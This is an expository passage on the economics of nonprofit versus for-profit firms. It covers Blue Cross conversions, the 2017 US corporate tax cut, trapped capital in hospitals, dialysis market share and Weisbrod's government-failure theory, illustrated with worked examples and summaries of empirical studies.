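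Managers usually said that they needed capital to compete, and their rivals were growing quickly. Enrollment in health maintenance organizations, which limit members to a network of doctors, rose by 173% between 1987 and 2001, and for-profits accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase. Enrollment in the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans fell from 87 million in 1980 to 66 million in the 1990s, according to California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield*.

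CareFirst's managers argued that it might not survive without more capital. Beaulieu found that it wanted the money largely to buy other insurers, and that growing was unlikely to lower its costs. She did the analysis for an advocacy group that took part in the hearings, but the enrollment figures support her. CareFirst's two plans had 51% of the Washington market in 2001, and the larger one had gained more than 45,000 members in a year. The sale to WellPoint did not go through, and CareFirst is still a nonprofit.

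The need for share capital ($K$ in the founder's choice) therefore seems to have mattered more for growing through takeovers than for staying in business. Managers may also have had personal reasons to convert. CareFirst's executives were due to receive bonuses if the sale went through, which would have given them a share of the company's value that they could not otherwise receive under the nondistribution constraint.

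The plans' warning about high-risk customers is harder to assess because many plans had begun to treat these customers differently before losing the exemption. GAO found that three of the six plans it studied already offered high-risk customers less comprehensive coverage than others. CareFirst's chief executive later said that competition had forced most plans to stop charging everyone the same rate. The exemption had helped keep the plans nonprofit without preserving the single rate that originally justified it.

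### The 2017 cut in corporate tax

An exemption also loses value when for-profit rivals pay less tax. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in December 2017, cut the top federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. For the example hospital in the previous section, with its $6 million surplus, the cut reduced the annual value of exemption by 30%, from $2.49 million to $1.734 million. The law also let for-profits deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, instead of only half.

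*Side Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017* (Liew and Murphy, 2024) compares how for-profit and nonprofit hospitals changed after the law passed. It uses data on 2,582 hospitals from 2015 to 2019 and leaves out states where fewer than 10% of hospitals were for-profit.

Between 2017 and 2018, for-profits' spending on equipment grew by about 20% relative to that of nonprofits. Their relative spending on buildings grew by about 70%, but this result is much less reliable because only about a fifth of the yearly hospital records included a figure for buildings. This relative spending had also been almost as high in 2015 as in 2018, so 2017 may have been a low year. Both increases were smaller by 2019. Salaries did not change significantly.

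For-profits may have used some of the tax saving to improve care. The share of their patients readmitted within 30 days fell in 2019 relative to nonprofits, but by only 0.12 percentage points, compared with an average of about 15.4%. Liew and Murphy also found that the increase in investment was concentrated in states that had voted Republican in 2016, which casts some doubt on the role of tax because the tax cut applied in every state. They suggest that hospitals in those states viewed the law more favorably, but the states may have differed in other ways.

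Their data on 425 Californian hospitals fit Hansmann's argument that corporate tax forces for-profits to charge higher prices to satisfy investors. For-profits' pre-tax profit margins fell relative to those of nonprofits in 2019, as expected if a lower tax rate let investors earn the same after-tax return from less pre-tax profit. If lower margins also mean lower prices, nonprofits lose some of their advantage even though they still pay no corporate tax.

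None of this shows that the tax cut drove nonprofit hospitals out of business or made them convert. Liew and Murphy excluded hospitals that switched between nonprofit and for-profit status, and they did not study market share. By the American Hospital Association's counts, for-profits ran 21% of community hospitals when the law passed and 24% in fiscal 2024. That rise is consistent with the tax explanation, but the pandemic or other events in those years could also have caused it.

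### Why founding is more sensitive to tax than survival

These cases are consistent if a tax can be large enough to stop a nonprofit from opening but too small to close an existing one. This is often because a new nonprofit still has to pay for a building.

Suppose a nonprofit fitness center would receive $1 million a year in fees and gifts and spend $920,000 on staff, supplies and repairs. Its founders would borrow $1.2 million at 6% to buy a building, so interest would take another $72,000 a year. That leaves $8,000, and the center can open. A property tax bill of $15,000 would turn this into a loss of $7,000, and sensible founders would give up the idea.

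An identical center that paid off its building decades ago pays no interest, so it has $80,000 left each year before the tax and $65,000 after. It may have to cut a program or postpone repairs, but it has no reason to close. A for-profit owner in the same position might sell the business, but a nonprofit's capital is trapped.

The protection lasts only until the old building wears out. The nonprofit must then find the money for a new one, which puts it in much the same position as a founder. Florida's homes were without their exemption for about eleven years, and few would have needed to replace a building in that time. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans have gone much longer without theirs, but an insurer's main capital is its financial reserves, which do not wear out. It needs to add to them mainly when it takes on more customers or its claims become more expensive.

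Repealing an exemption would probably reduce nonprofits' market share slowly. Existing nonprofits would keep most of their capacity for years, but fewer new ones would open, and those that wanted to expand would have less money. The share would fall fastest where demand was growing and for-profits were ready to meet it. In markets such as fitness centers, where for-profits seem to target different customers, some demand might go unmet.

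## Hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis clinics as demand rises and falls

Nonprofits' share of a market can change because of what for-profits do, as it did in American health care and education. In Lakdawalla and Philipson's market model, this should be common because for-profits respond first to any change in demand. American hospitals have mostly behaved as the model predicts, but nonprofit dialysis clinics were more likely to close than for-profit ones, even though the number of patients was growing.

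### Why for-profits respond first

The model begins with founders who care about both how much their organization produces and how much money they make. Suppose no clinic can operate at an average cost below $100 per visit. An owner who wants only profit will leave the business if the price stays below $100. A founder who values each visit at $10 would keep operating at a price of $90, as long as someone covers the $10 loss.

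Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, show that valuing output affects a firm's decisions in the same way as having lower costs. A profit-maximizing firm expands until the cost of producing one more unit, $c$, equals the price, $p$. A founder who values each unit at $v$ expands until

$$c = p + v, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad c - v = p.$$

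The founder therefore produces as much as a profit-maximizer whose units each cost $v$ less.

Such founders give up little by choosing the nonprofit form. Competition keeps the price at or below $100, so they would make no profit anyway, and nonprofits receive tax breaks and donations. If there were enough of these founders to serve everyone for less than $100, no for-profit could survive. So if a market contains both kinds of firm, these founders or the donations they rely on must be scarce.

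For-profits supply whatever demand is left over. They enter when the price is above $100 and leave when it is below, which keeps it at about $100. This makes them the *marginal firms*, the ones that come and go when demand changes slightly. Their output is

$$F = Q - N - G$$

where $Q$ is total demand at that price, $N$ is what nonprofits supply and $G$ is what government supplies.

Suppose donations support 60 units of nonprofit output and government supplies nothing. When demand is 100, for-profits supply 40 units and nonprofits have 60% of the market. If demand rises to 200, for-profits supply 140 and the nonprofit share falls to 30%, although no nonprofit has failed. If demand then drops back to 100, the extra for-profits leave and the nonprofit share returns to 60%. The nonprofit share could fall in the same way in any market where demand grows faster than nonprofits can raise money,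 including AI.

Larger tax breaks raise nonprofits' share of output. If demand is 200 units and a new tax break lets the same donations support 70 nonprofit units instead of 60, for-profit output falls from 140 to 130 and the nonprofit share rises from 30% to 35%. Customers still pay $100 because for-profits still set the price. Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006) conclude in *The nonprofit sector and industry performance* that regulating nonprofits may have little or no effect on the industry's overall performance.

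Each additional unit that government supplies replaces one for-profit unit. If government starts to supply 20 of the 200 units, for-profit output falls from 140 to 120 and nonprofits still supply 60. Nonprofits' share of the whole market stays at 30%, but their share of private output rises to 33%.

Hospitals fit this model awkwardly because so little of their revenue comes from donations. Philipson and Lakdawalla compare donors to investors who want a return in services instead of money, but accept that the comparison applies mainly outside health care. The model's arithmetic is the same whatever stops nonprofits from expanding. For hospitals, the limit could be the number of people willing to found one, or the difficulty of raising capital without selling shares.

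### Who grew when demand grew

The best support for the model comes from the decline of public hospitals. *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry* (Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan, 2003) reports that the public share of American hospital beds fell from about 31% in 1971 to 24% in 1992. For-profit hospitals gained almost all of that share, rising from 6% to 12%, while the nonprofit share barely moved, from 63% to 64%.

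This is good evidence that for-profits are the marginal firms but poor evidence of why. Malani and colleagues found that contract failure theory makes the same prediction, as it does in many other cases. When public hospitals close, the remaining hospitals can earn more, so a founder gives up more income by choosing the nonprofit form. Growing demand has the same effect.

Hansmann (1987) and Steinwald and Neuhauser (1970) both found that for-profits held more of the market where population had grown quickly. But Steinwald and Neuhauser also found that the for-profit share grew less where incomes grew faster, which is odd if richer people buy more hospital care. Before 1966, they found, for-profits lost market share again whenever growth slowed, partly because some converted to nonprofits. Nonprofit hospitals therefore seem to have expanded slowly rather than stayed at a fixed size like the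 60 units in the example.

Researchers have also tested the model on nursing homes. In a 1998 working paper, *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, Lakdawalla and Philipson predicted that nonprofits would hold a smaller share where government subsidized more of the demand. Their data on American states from 1989 to 1994 pointed in that direction, but Malani and colleagues report that the effect of Medicaid subsidies was not statistically significant. The model also implies that nonprofits should be larger than for-profits, because their founders value output. In a 1995 survey, Philipson and Lakdawalla found that nonprofit nursing homes had an average of 6.5 more beds, or about 5% more. But Philipson had earlier found that for-profit homes were more than 10% larger between 1989 and 1994.

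More recently, for-profit nursing homes have spread in the Netherlands, where nonprofits used to run almost all nursing homes. Bos, Kruse and Jeurissen (2020), in *For-Profit Nursing Homes in the Netherlands*, found that this happened mainly because nonprofits responded slowly as demand grew and changed. The law still banned nursing homes from distributing profits, but changes in other rules let for-profits get around the ban.

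Demand helps for-profits only if they can get paid for meeting it. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes*, a comparison of four countries, attributes much of the growth of for-profit hospitals to public payment and access to capital. When Medicare and Medicaid began in the United States in the 1960s, they paid for-profit hospitals more than nonprofits. In Britain, the National Health Service sidelined for-profit hospitals in 1948, and they have grown slowly since. For-profits in the United States that seem to respond quickly to demand may be responding partly to generous payment.

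### Hospitals that stay after demand has fallen

Demand for hospital care began to fall in the 1980s as treatment improved and insurers pressed for shorter stays. Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days patients spent in American short-stay hospitals fell by 45%, but the number of beds fell by only 25%. Hansmann and colleagues thought trapped capital might explain much of the difference.

Suppose a half-empty hospital would sell for $50 million and earns $1 million a year. A for-profit owner who could earn 6% elsewhere would make $3 million a year by selling it and investing the proceeds. If the owner refused to sell, someone else might buy the company and close the empty wards. A nonprofit faces neither pressure, so its managers can keep every ward open as long as revenue covers running costs, and for longer if they have savings to spend. The managers may believe this is their duty, and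 the doctors who work there have an interest in keeping the wards open.

Hansmann and colleagues tested this by comparing hospital capacity across 12,753 urban zip codes in 1985 and 1994. They divided each hospital's beds among the surrounding zip codes, giving more to the closer ones. They used the number of older people enrolled in Medicare as a stand-in for demand. They compared zip codes within the same metropolitan area so that differences between cities would not distort the results.

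The table gives their estimates of how strongly each kind of hospital responded to a fall in the older population, and changes across the whole sample. The last two columns show closures and openings as a percentage of the hospitals of that kind in 1985.

| Ownership | Change in beds, 1985–94 | Cut in beds for each 1% fall in older population | Closed | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | −21.4% | 0.146% | 22% | 9% |
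| Public | −29.6% | 0.110% | 13% | 2% |
| Religious nonprofit | −32.5% | 0.109% | 8% | 3% |
| Secular nonprofit | −20.0% | 0.043% | 11% | 4% |

For-profit hospitals responded more than three times as strongly to changes in demand as secular nonprofits did. The difference is far larger than the margins of error, and it hardly changed when Hansmann and colleagues accounted for the initial number of beds in each area. For-profits also cut beds much faster in markets dominated by a few hospitals, while secular nonprofits did not. A dominant hospital gains more from removing surplus beds, but this matters only to managers who put profit ahead of size.

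Religious hospitals responded about two and a half times as strongly as secular nonprofit hospitals, although both are subject to the nondistribution constraint. Hansmann and colleagues suggest that a church acts somewhat like an owner, because it has some control over its hospitals and can benefit from their savings. Public hospitals responded about as much as religious ones, which may be because governments also have other uses for their money. If this is right, capital gets trapped mainly where no outside body has both the power to move it and a reason to do so.

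All of these responses are small. If the older population of an area fell by 10%, for-profit hospitals would be expected to cut about 15 of every 1,000 beds and secular nonprofits 4 or 5. The study measured only the response to local changes in population, but most of the fall in demand came from shorter stays across the country. Total beds fell by almost the same percentage at for-profits and secular nonprofits. Hansmann and colleagues point out that nonprofits tended to be in areas with more surplus beds, which gave them more reason to cut. Even so, their evidence shows that trapped capital makes nonprofits slower to cut beds, but it doesn't show that trapped capital accounts for most of the empty ones.

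Beds in religious hospitals fell the most, partly because 56 of the 445 hospitals became secular nonprofits during the period, which moved their beds to another row of the table.

Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues (2005), in *Does the Profit Motive Make Jack Nimble?*, studied openings and closures among all American hospitals from 1984 to 2000. For-profits consistently opened and closed at higher rates than nonprofits. They were also more likely to enter when demand rose and to leave when it fell. Belonging to a chain made a for-profit hospital less likely to close but did not affect a nonprofit's likelihood of closing.

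These findings fit Lakdawalla and Philipson's model, which Chakravarty and colleagues adapted, and the trapped-capital explanation equally well, because for-profits leave first under both. In the model, nonprofits stay because their founders value output enough to accept a lower price, and people like them would found the same hospitals again. The trapped-capital explanation doesn't require founders with these preferences.

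### Dialysis

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, has covered kidney failure at any age since 1973. The condition then became much more common, so demand for dialysis grew for decades. If for-profits are the marginal firms, they should have gained share in this market while nonprofits changed little.

*For-Profit Status & Industry Evolution in Health Care Markets* (Wilson, 2013) analyzed more than 20 years of annual records covering every American dialysis facility. For-profit companies ran 52% of the facilities in 1988 and 79% in 2008, so the share run by others fell from 48% to 21%. That drop could have happened without any closures if the total number of facilities had grown to 2.3 times its 1988 level. Wilson also found that for-profits were more likely to open and that their openings responded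 more broadly to demand.

But nonprofit clinics were more likely to close than for-profit ones, and their closures depended more on demand. This is the reverse of what Chakravarty and colleagues found for hospitals, and neither the model nor trapped capital predicts it. This may be partly because some dialysis clinics belong to hospitals. A hospital that closes its dialysis unit can use the rooms and staff for other patients, so even capital trapped in the hospital can leave dialysis.

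Wilson concluded that for-profits had an advantage in everyday competition. They provided more treatments than nonprofits facing similar demand and competition, and a for-profit clinic affected its rivals' survival more than a nonprofit clinic did. A lower cost of opening new clinics would not obviously explain why existing nonprofits closed more often. According to Wilson, Chakravarty and colleagues had concluded the opposite about hospitals, that for-profits grew because they could enter more cheaply, despite higher running costs.

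It is less clear why for-profit clinics had an advantage in dialysis. Lower costs are a more plausible explanation than lower prices or better care, and several earlier studies found them. LPE Project's *A Dialysis Duopoly* argues that Medicare's payment per session stayed nearly flat from 1980 to 2011 while costs rose, which drove out nonprofit and hospital-based clinics. A nonprofit with higher costs could survive at that price only if donors or a parent hospital covered the loss. Lower prices probably don't explain the advantage, since Medicare covers 82% of patients and sets the rate it pays clinics. Better care probably doesn't either, because the studies Wilson reviewed mostly found for-profit care to be worse or no different.

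Referrals may also have mattered, because patients tend to go where their doctors send them. Wilson suggests that the large chains gained patients through their growing ties with kidney specialists. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Ties, Market Structure, Commercial Prices, and Medical Director Compensation in Dialysis*, found that the share of facilities with a physician among their owners rose from 11.4% in 2005 to 29.1% in 2019. Over the same period, the share run by the two largest chains, DaVita and Fresenius, rose from 59.1% to 77.1%. However, much of the shift to for-profits came before 2005, so these figures can't show that doctors' ownership started that shift.

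Chains also bought existing clinics. In *Comments on Eliason et al*, a set of slides on later research, Wilson attributed the rise of for-profits to these purchases as well as to faster entry. When a for-profit chain buys a nonprofit clinic, the nonprofit share falls even though the clinic stays open and treats the same patients.

### Takeovers of nonprofit hospitals

A nonprofit hospital's board can also hand over control, usually to a system that runs several hospitals. Enough of these transfers could free capital that would otherwise stay trapped. In *Control Without Ownership* (2025, revised January 2026), Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios examined how often control changed hands at 3,209 nonprofit and 1,082 for-profit hospitals between 2001 and 2018.

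Hospital systems took over 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year. The rate for similar nonprofits was about 2 percentage points lower. This gap was wider among hospitals in financial trouble, growing by 1.2 points for each 10-point difference in profit margin. About 0.9% of for-profits closed each year, and the rate for nonprofits was 0.7 points lower.

Providing poor care or little charity care did not make a nonprofit more likely to be taken over. Takeovers therefore put some pressure on nonprofits that lose money but apparently none on those that neglect their mission.

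Managers have good reason to resist takeovers. In a typical year, 12% of nonprofit hospitals changed their chief executive, and a takeover raised that rate by about 10 percentage points for the next few years. But Lewellen and colleagues attribute more than half of the gap in takeover rates between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals to state law. Many states require the attorney general, a court or another public body to approve the acquisition of a nonprofit hospital. The takeover rate for nonprofits was 3.7 percentage points lower than for for-profits in states that required such approval, and 1.1 points lower in states that did not.

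States with approval laws may differ in other ways, so Lewellen and colleagues also compared hospitals in regional markets that cross state borders. The effect remained, but it was larger for sales to for-profit buyers and statistically significant only for those sales. The laws therefore help preserve the nonprofit share, which sales to other nonprofits would not have changed.

The laws can also backfire. They deterred takeovers of struggling hospitals as much as those of healthy ones, and nonprofits in poor financial health were more likely to close in states with these laws. But the overall closure rate for nonprofits was not significantly higher in those states, so the harm seems to be confined to the weakest hospitals.

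Hospitals also change their legal form. Hansmann and colleagues counted 45 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profits between 1985 and 1994, and 27 for-profits that became nonprofits. They think many of the 27 converted because falling profits left their owners with less to lose by giving up the right to profit. Such conversions raise the nonprofit share of hospitals when the business is becoming less profitable.

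### Old hospitals and new ones

In 1985, nonprofits ran 80% of the private hospitals in Hansmann and colleagues' sample. Of the private hospitals that opened over the next nine years, only 61% were nonprofits. The 80% reflects founders' decisions over many decades, often before Medicare and Medicaid existed, when hospitals had to treat far more people who could not pay. The 61% better indicates which form founders preferred in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

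Nonprofits still accounted for 61% of new hospitals, so the form had clearly not lost its appeal. But part of that share may reflect earlier nonprofit growth, because an established nonprofit can pay for a new hospital out of surpluses from its old ones, which a new founder can't do.

Hansmann and colleagues believe that many service industries go through a similar change. Nonprofits are important early on, before customers have insurance or another way to pay and before the service is standardized enough that for-profit firms can provide it well. Later the nonprofits lose their special purpose but keep their buildings and much of their market share. Hansmann and colleagues give savings banks as their main historical example and health insurers as a more recent one. To speed up nonprofits' exit, they suggest withdrawing tax exemptions from hospitals that provide little free care, or limiting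 boards' freedom to refuse offers from buyers.

It is uncertain whether faster exit would be an improvement. Surplus beds cost money, and Kessler and McClellan had earlier found higher spending and higher death rates among heart attack patients in areas with more capacity per patient. But closing beds and later rebuilding them is expensive too.

A small nonprofit share is as hard to interpret as a large one. In dialysis, the nonprofit share fell to about 21%, but this is evidence of a real disadvantage only because nonprofits also closed more often than their rivals.

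## Public goods that government does not supply

Tax breaks and trapped capital help explain why nonprofits last, but not what people originally wanted from them. Weisbrod argues that when an elected government supplies what the majority wants, other people get too little of some public goods, or the wrong kind, and some of them will pay a nonprofit to supply more. Economists call this *government failure*. If he is right, nonprofits should do more where people's wishes differ more. Researchers have found that they do, but only slightly. Nonprofits also tend to be more common where government gives them more money, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict.

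### A town of seven voters

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972, published 1975), Weisbrod imagined seven people who share the cost of a public good equally through their taxes and decide by majority vote how much to buy. His diagram has no quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an acre of park costs the town $700 a year, or $100 per voter. Each additional acre is worth $20 less to a voter than the one before. Each voter wants the town to add acres until the next one would be worth less than $100 to them.

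| Voter | Acres wanted | Value of a ninth acre | Value of a tenth acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $20 | $0 |
| 2 | 6 | $40 | $20 |
| 3 | 7 | $60 | $40 |
| 4 | 8 | $80 | $60 |
| 5 | 12 | $160 | $140 |
| 6 | 16 | $240 | $220 |
| 7 | 20 | $320 | $300 |
| Whole town | | $920 | $780 |

Four of the seven voters want at least eight acres, but only three want a ninth. The town therefore stops at eight, the amount preferred by voter 4, the median voter. Voters 1, 2 and 3 pay for more park than they want, while voters 5, 6 and 7 get less than they want.

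The town would be better off with ten acres, since the ninth and tenth are each worth more than $700 to the seven voters combined. The vote doesn't produce this result because it counts how many people want another acre, not how much they want it. Everyone could agree if each person's tax matched what the next acre was worth to them. But government can't know these values, and people who expected to be taxed on them would pretend to care less about parks.

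Now suppose that all seven voters want eight acres. The town again buys eight, and everyone is content. A ninth acre would be worth $80 to each voter, or $560 in total, so nobody has a reason to found a parks charity. The median voter wants the same amount in both towns, but only the town where voters want different amounts has unmet demand. Economists call this variation *demand heterogeneity*, and Weisbrod expected nonprofits to do more where there is more of it.

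Variation in demand gives nonprofits something to supply only if some people want more than the median voter. If the seven voters wanted 1, 2, 3, 8, 8, 8 and 8 acres, their demands would vary widely, but the town would buy eight acres and nobody would want more. This makes the theory harder to test, because measures of a population's diversity do not show how many people want more than the government supplies.

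People also want different kinds of goods. Weisbrod pointed out that something can be a public good for one group and worthless to everyone else, and gave Catholics and water-sports enthusiasts as examples.

### How to get more park

Voters 1, 2 and 3 can do little except move away, campaign for lower taxes or put up with the situation. Voters 5, 6 and 7 have more choices.

They could also move to a town with more parks. But moving is expensive, and people choose where to live for many other reasons, so Weisbrod expected considerable disagreement to remain in most places.

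They could instead form a smaller government, such as a park district that taxes only the three of them. A ninth acre would then cost each about $233. Voters 6 and 7 would outvote voter 5, who values it at only $160. The new government would also have a dissatisfied minority, and voters 1 to 4 could still use the park for free.

Voters can also buy a private substitute, such as a large garden. Weisbrod's examples include locks and guard dogs in place of police, sprinklers in place of a fire department, and a ship's radar in place of a lighthouse. The buyer decides where a private substitute goes and when to use it, whereas everyone who uses a park must accept the same location and opening hours. But if voters 5, 6 and 7 each buy a garden, together they may spend more than an extra acre of park would have cost, and the rest of the town gains almost nothing.

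Weisbrod expected people to buy more private substitutes for public goods as they grew richer. He thought that very poor people can afford neither, people with somewhat more money favor the shared good, and richer people increasingly buy their own. He cited the shift from public transport to private cars and from libraries to paperbacks. If he was right, rising incomes would eventually lead for-profit companies, instead of nonprofits, to meet some of the demand that government leaves unmet.

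Finally, the three voters could fund a nonprofit. The ninth acre is worth $720 to them, $20 more than it costs. If they gave $150, $235 and $315, each would come out slightly ahead.

This explains why the voters would pay for more park, but not why they would pay a nonprofit to provide it. They could hire a landscaping company to create the extra acre and open it to the public. One reason to prefer a nonprofit is contract failure, since the voters might not trust the company with their gifts. Weisbrod's explanation therefore seems to depend on contract failure theory, which it is supposed to rival.

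### Free-riding and subsidies

Each of the three donors would be better off if the others paid more. If one of them convinced the others that they cared much less about parks than they really did, the other two could not cover the shortfall, and the town would not get its ninth acre. Even if the plan worked, voters 1 to 4 would get $200 worth of enjoyment from an acre they had not helped pay for. Economists call this *free-riding*. It is a bigger problem in a real town, where thousands of people might benefit and a single gift rarely determines whether the park gets built.

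Weisbrod suggested several reasons why people give anyway. Some enjoy giving, or like to see others benefit. Some want the esteem of their neighbors, and he thought the social pressure to give to organizations such as the Red Cross differed only in degree from the pressure to pay tax. Donors may also get something for themselves, such as their name on a hospital wing or, from one organization he mentioned, a road atlas for a $3 donation.

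Government can also make giving cheaper. Suppose the charity has paid for the ninth acre and is considering a tenth. The tenth acre is worth a combined $660 to voters 5, 6 and 7, so they will not pay the full $700. The town will not pay for it either, because voter 4 would owe $100 in tax for something worth $60. But if the town offers to pay 30% of the cost, or $30 per voter, voters 3 and 4 gain more than they pay. Voters 5, 6 and 7 together would pay $90 in tax and $490 in gifts for an acre worth $660 to them. Five of the seven voters are better off, so the town could vote to subsidize a tenth acre even though it would vote against paying for one entirely with taxes.

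Weisbrod used this argument to explain why American taxpayers can deduct gifts to some nonprofits, and why the federal government gave nonprofit hospitals grants for new buildings. A donor who deducts a gift and whose top tax rate is 30% gives up only 70 cents for each dollar the charity receives. Weisbrod thought the subsidy should ideally be larger for gifts that benefit more people. In practice a gift was either fully deductible or not deductible at all, which he considered a reasonable rule of thumb.

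### Roads, schools and hospitals in sixteenth-century England

Some people want a new public good before others do. While only a minority wants it, a government that follows the majority will not supply it, so the minority must rely on nonprofits. Weisbrod therefore predicted that nonprofits would usually supply a public good before government did.

His main historical case was sixteenth-century England, where government provided few civilian services. Relying on a 1959 history by W. K. Jordan, he reported that private charities paid for schools, hospitals, libraries and toll-free roads. They also funded bridges, dikes, drainage canals, waterworks, docks and firefighting equipment. Most of these are now government responsibilities. Private interests also pressed the central government to carry out projects, as one would expect if they wanted more public goods than they could pay for themselves.

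The case of sixteenth-century England shows that donors can fund a very wide range of public goods. It is weaker evidence for the voting model, because few people there could vote. Weisbrod anticipated this kind of objection by assuming only that politics leaves many people dissatisfied, but that is true of almost any government. A state that could not raise much tax would also have left roads and schools to charity, even if all its subjects had wanted the same things.

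It is also unclear how often the charities came first. Weisbrod quoted a 1905 history by B. Kirkman Gray in which town governments added to what philanthropists were doing. This fits Weisbrod's prediction, but he did not say when charities and government began to supply each good. He thought it made no real difference which of the two supplemented the other.

If the prediction is right, a nonprofit can lose its purpose once most people want what it supplies, because government can then tax everyone to provide it. Weisbrod reasoned that if a good is purely public, meaning that one person's use doesn't interfere with another's, an extra unit from government should eventually replace a unit from another source. The nonprofit would then need to find something else that only a minority wants, or live off its trapped capital.

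### Unmet demand for private goods

Government also supplies some goods that are mostly private, and people may want more of these than it provides. Weisbrod's clearest prediction about nonprofit market share was that for-profit companies would meet most of that demand, and that nonprofits would be important mainly where the government service was a public good.

Employment services mostly help one worker find one job, so nonprofits should have a small share of the market. In a study of hiring by 75 Chicago firms between 1960 and 1963, almost 98% of workers had found their jobs through private channels, nearly 2% through the public employment service and about 0.5% through nonprofits. But the private channels included advertisements, direct applications and referrals from other workers, so for-profit agencies had only part of the 98%. Those agencies kept their lists of vacancies confidential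 and made money from information that many people could have used at once.

Weisbrod and his colleague A. James Lee compared the services that public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals offered. Nonprofits accounted for 73% of hospital spending and for-profits for 5%. Weisbrod and Lee classed 21 services as mainly collective because many people benefit from them at once. An emergency department, for example, makes everyone in a town safer, including people who never use it. Among hospitals with fewer than 50 beds in 1969, 80.3% of public hospitals and 78.5% of nonprofits had an emergency department, compared with 58.7% of for-profits. All 21 collective services were more typical of public and nonprofit hospitals, while the nine services they classed as private were more typical of for-profits.

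These results support the idea that nonprofit hospitals resemble public ones, but they do not explain why nonprofits also provide most of the country's ordinary surgery and maternity care. Weisbrod acknowledged that much of what hospitals do is a private service. His explanation also relies mainly on donations ($D$ in the founder's choice), which are a tiny part of hospital revenue. Unmet demand for public goods may have helped start many hospitals, but it is unlikely to account for their funding now.

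### Are there more nonprofits where people differ more?

It would be difficult to ask everyone in a country how much of each public good they want. Most researchers have instead measured how much people differ in religion, ethnicity, income or age. One index of religious diversity is

$$H = 1 - \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to religion $i$. If everyone has the same religion, $H$ is zero. If 50% of people are Catholic, 40% Protestant and 10% Jewish, it is 0.352.

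Weisbrod made an early attempt to test the theory with American data from 1929 to 1969. He expected government's share of the economy, excluding defense, to be smaller when the population was more diverse. Five of his six measures of diversity were associated with a smaller share, but only those for religion and race were statistically significant. He had only 24 observations for 13 explanatory variables, too few to separate their effects reliably.

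Lu (2017), in *Does Population Heterogeneity Really Matter to Nonprofit Sector Size?*, combined 491 estimates of the relationship between diversity and the size of the nonprofit sector from 37 studies. Of these estimates, 265 were positive, 194 were negative and 32 were recorded as zero. The average correlation was 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.050). Taken at face value, this means that diversity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in nonprofit size.

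The average depended on the kind of diversity:

| Kind of diversity | Number of estimates | Average correlation with nonprofit size |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 11 | 0.147 |
| Religion | 42 | 0.147 |
| Education | 45 | 0.072 |
| Age | 57 | 0.059 |
| Urban or rural location | 34 | 0.033 (not significant) |
| Origin | 15 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Ethnicity | 144 | 0.020 |
| Income | 65 | 0.016 (not significant) |
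| Employment status | 65 | −0.037 |
| Gender | 13 | −0.120 |

Language and religion had the strongest positive correlations. This makes sense if people who speak different languages or follow different faiths want different schools and welfare services, though religious diversity also fits the theory that founders set up nonprofits to spread their beliefs. The income result fits Weisbrod's theory less well, because he expected differences in income to produce differences in demand.

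The true relationship could be stronger than these averages suggest. Lu recorded a result as zero when a study reported only that it was not significant. The measures of diversity are also poor substitutes for unmet demand, as the town whose voters want 1, 2, 3, 8, 8, 8 and 8 acres shows. But the overall result may be less certain than its narrow confidence interval implies, because three studies supplied 143 of the 491 estimates, and estimates from the same study are likely to share its errors.

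Diversity may also make nonprofits harder to fund. Lu cites research in which people in more diverse communities trusted each other less, took part in fewer local groups and gave less to community organizations. People who want different things may struggle to agree on a joint project. A diverse town could have more unmet demand but fewer people willing to pay to meet it. The small average correlation could then be the net result of two much larger, opposing effects.

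Following the same places over time should give better evidence. Matsunaga and Yamauchi (2004), in *Is the Government Failure Theory Still Relevant?*, did this with 400 yearly observations on American states from 1992 to 1999. They controlled for changes that affected every state in the same year and found that greater diversity was associated with a larger nonprofit sector. However, the makeup of a state's population usually changes little in eight years, so their result depends on small changes in measured diversity.

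Studies of counties disagree. *Socioeconomic Diversity, Political Engagement, and the Density of Nonprofit Organizations* (Kim, 2015) used data on more than 3,000 American counties and found more nonprofits per resident in those with more income inequality. *Community Variations in the Size and Scope of the Nonprofit Sector* (Grønbjerg and Paarlberg, 2001) examined Indiana's 92 counties and found no support for explanations based on demand. The resources available to nonprofits and the social structure of each county did help predict how many nonprofits it had.

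Resources may therefore matter at least as much as unmet demand. Jeong and Cui (2018) explain in *Testing Theories of Nonprofit Density* that nonprofits should be more common where poverty, crime or unemployment is high if they respond to needs that government has not met, and where donors and government grants are available if they depend on local resources. In a doctoral dissertation, Shea (2012) added local resources to Weisbrod's theory and found that both financial and intellectual capital were important to the formation of nonprofits. The two explanations are compatible, because a new charity needs both people who want its services and people who can pay for them.

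### What the studies leave out

Most of these studies count the nonprofits in a place or add up their spending or employees. These figures can be misleading about market share, because nonprofits can grow while their share falls, as happened in American health care.

Only four of the 37 studies in Lu's review measured market share, three in education and one in Japanese long-term care. At least one of the education studies, by Estelle James, compared private schools with public ones, so it could not show whether nonprofits were gaining market share relative to for-profits. The four studies supplied 30 of the 54 estimates in a mixed category, where Lu found an average correlation of 0.077. That is higher than the 0.021 for studies that counted organizations, but still small.

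Most of the studies also compare places at a single time, so they cannot separate founding from survival.

Lu notes that some democracies give minorities power in proportion to their votes. Politicians there may need to offer public services that minorities want, so a diverse population could lead to more government spending and leave less for nonprofits to do. Weisbrod's prediction should be most reliable where a bare majority can decide everything.

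### When government pays the nonprofits

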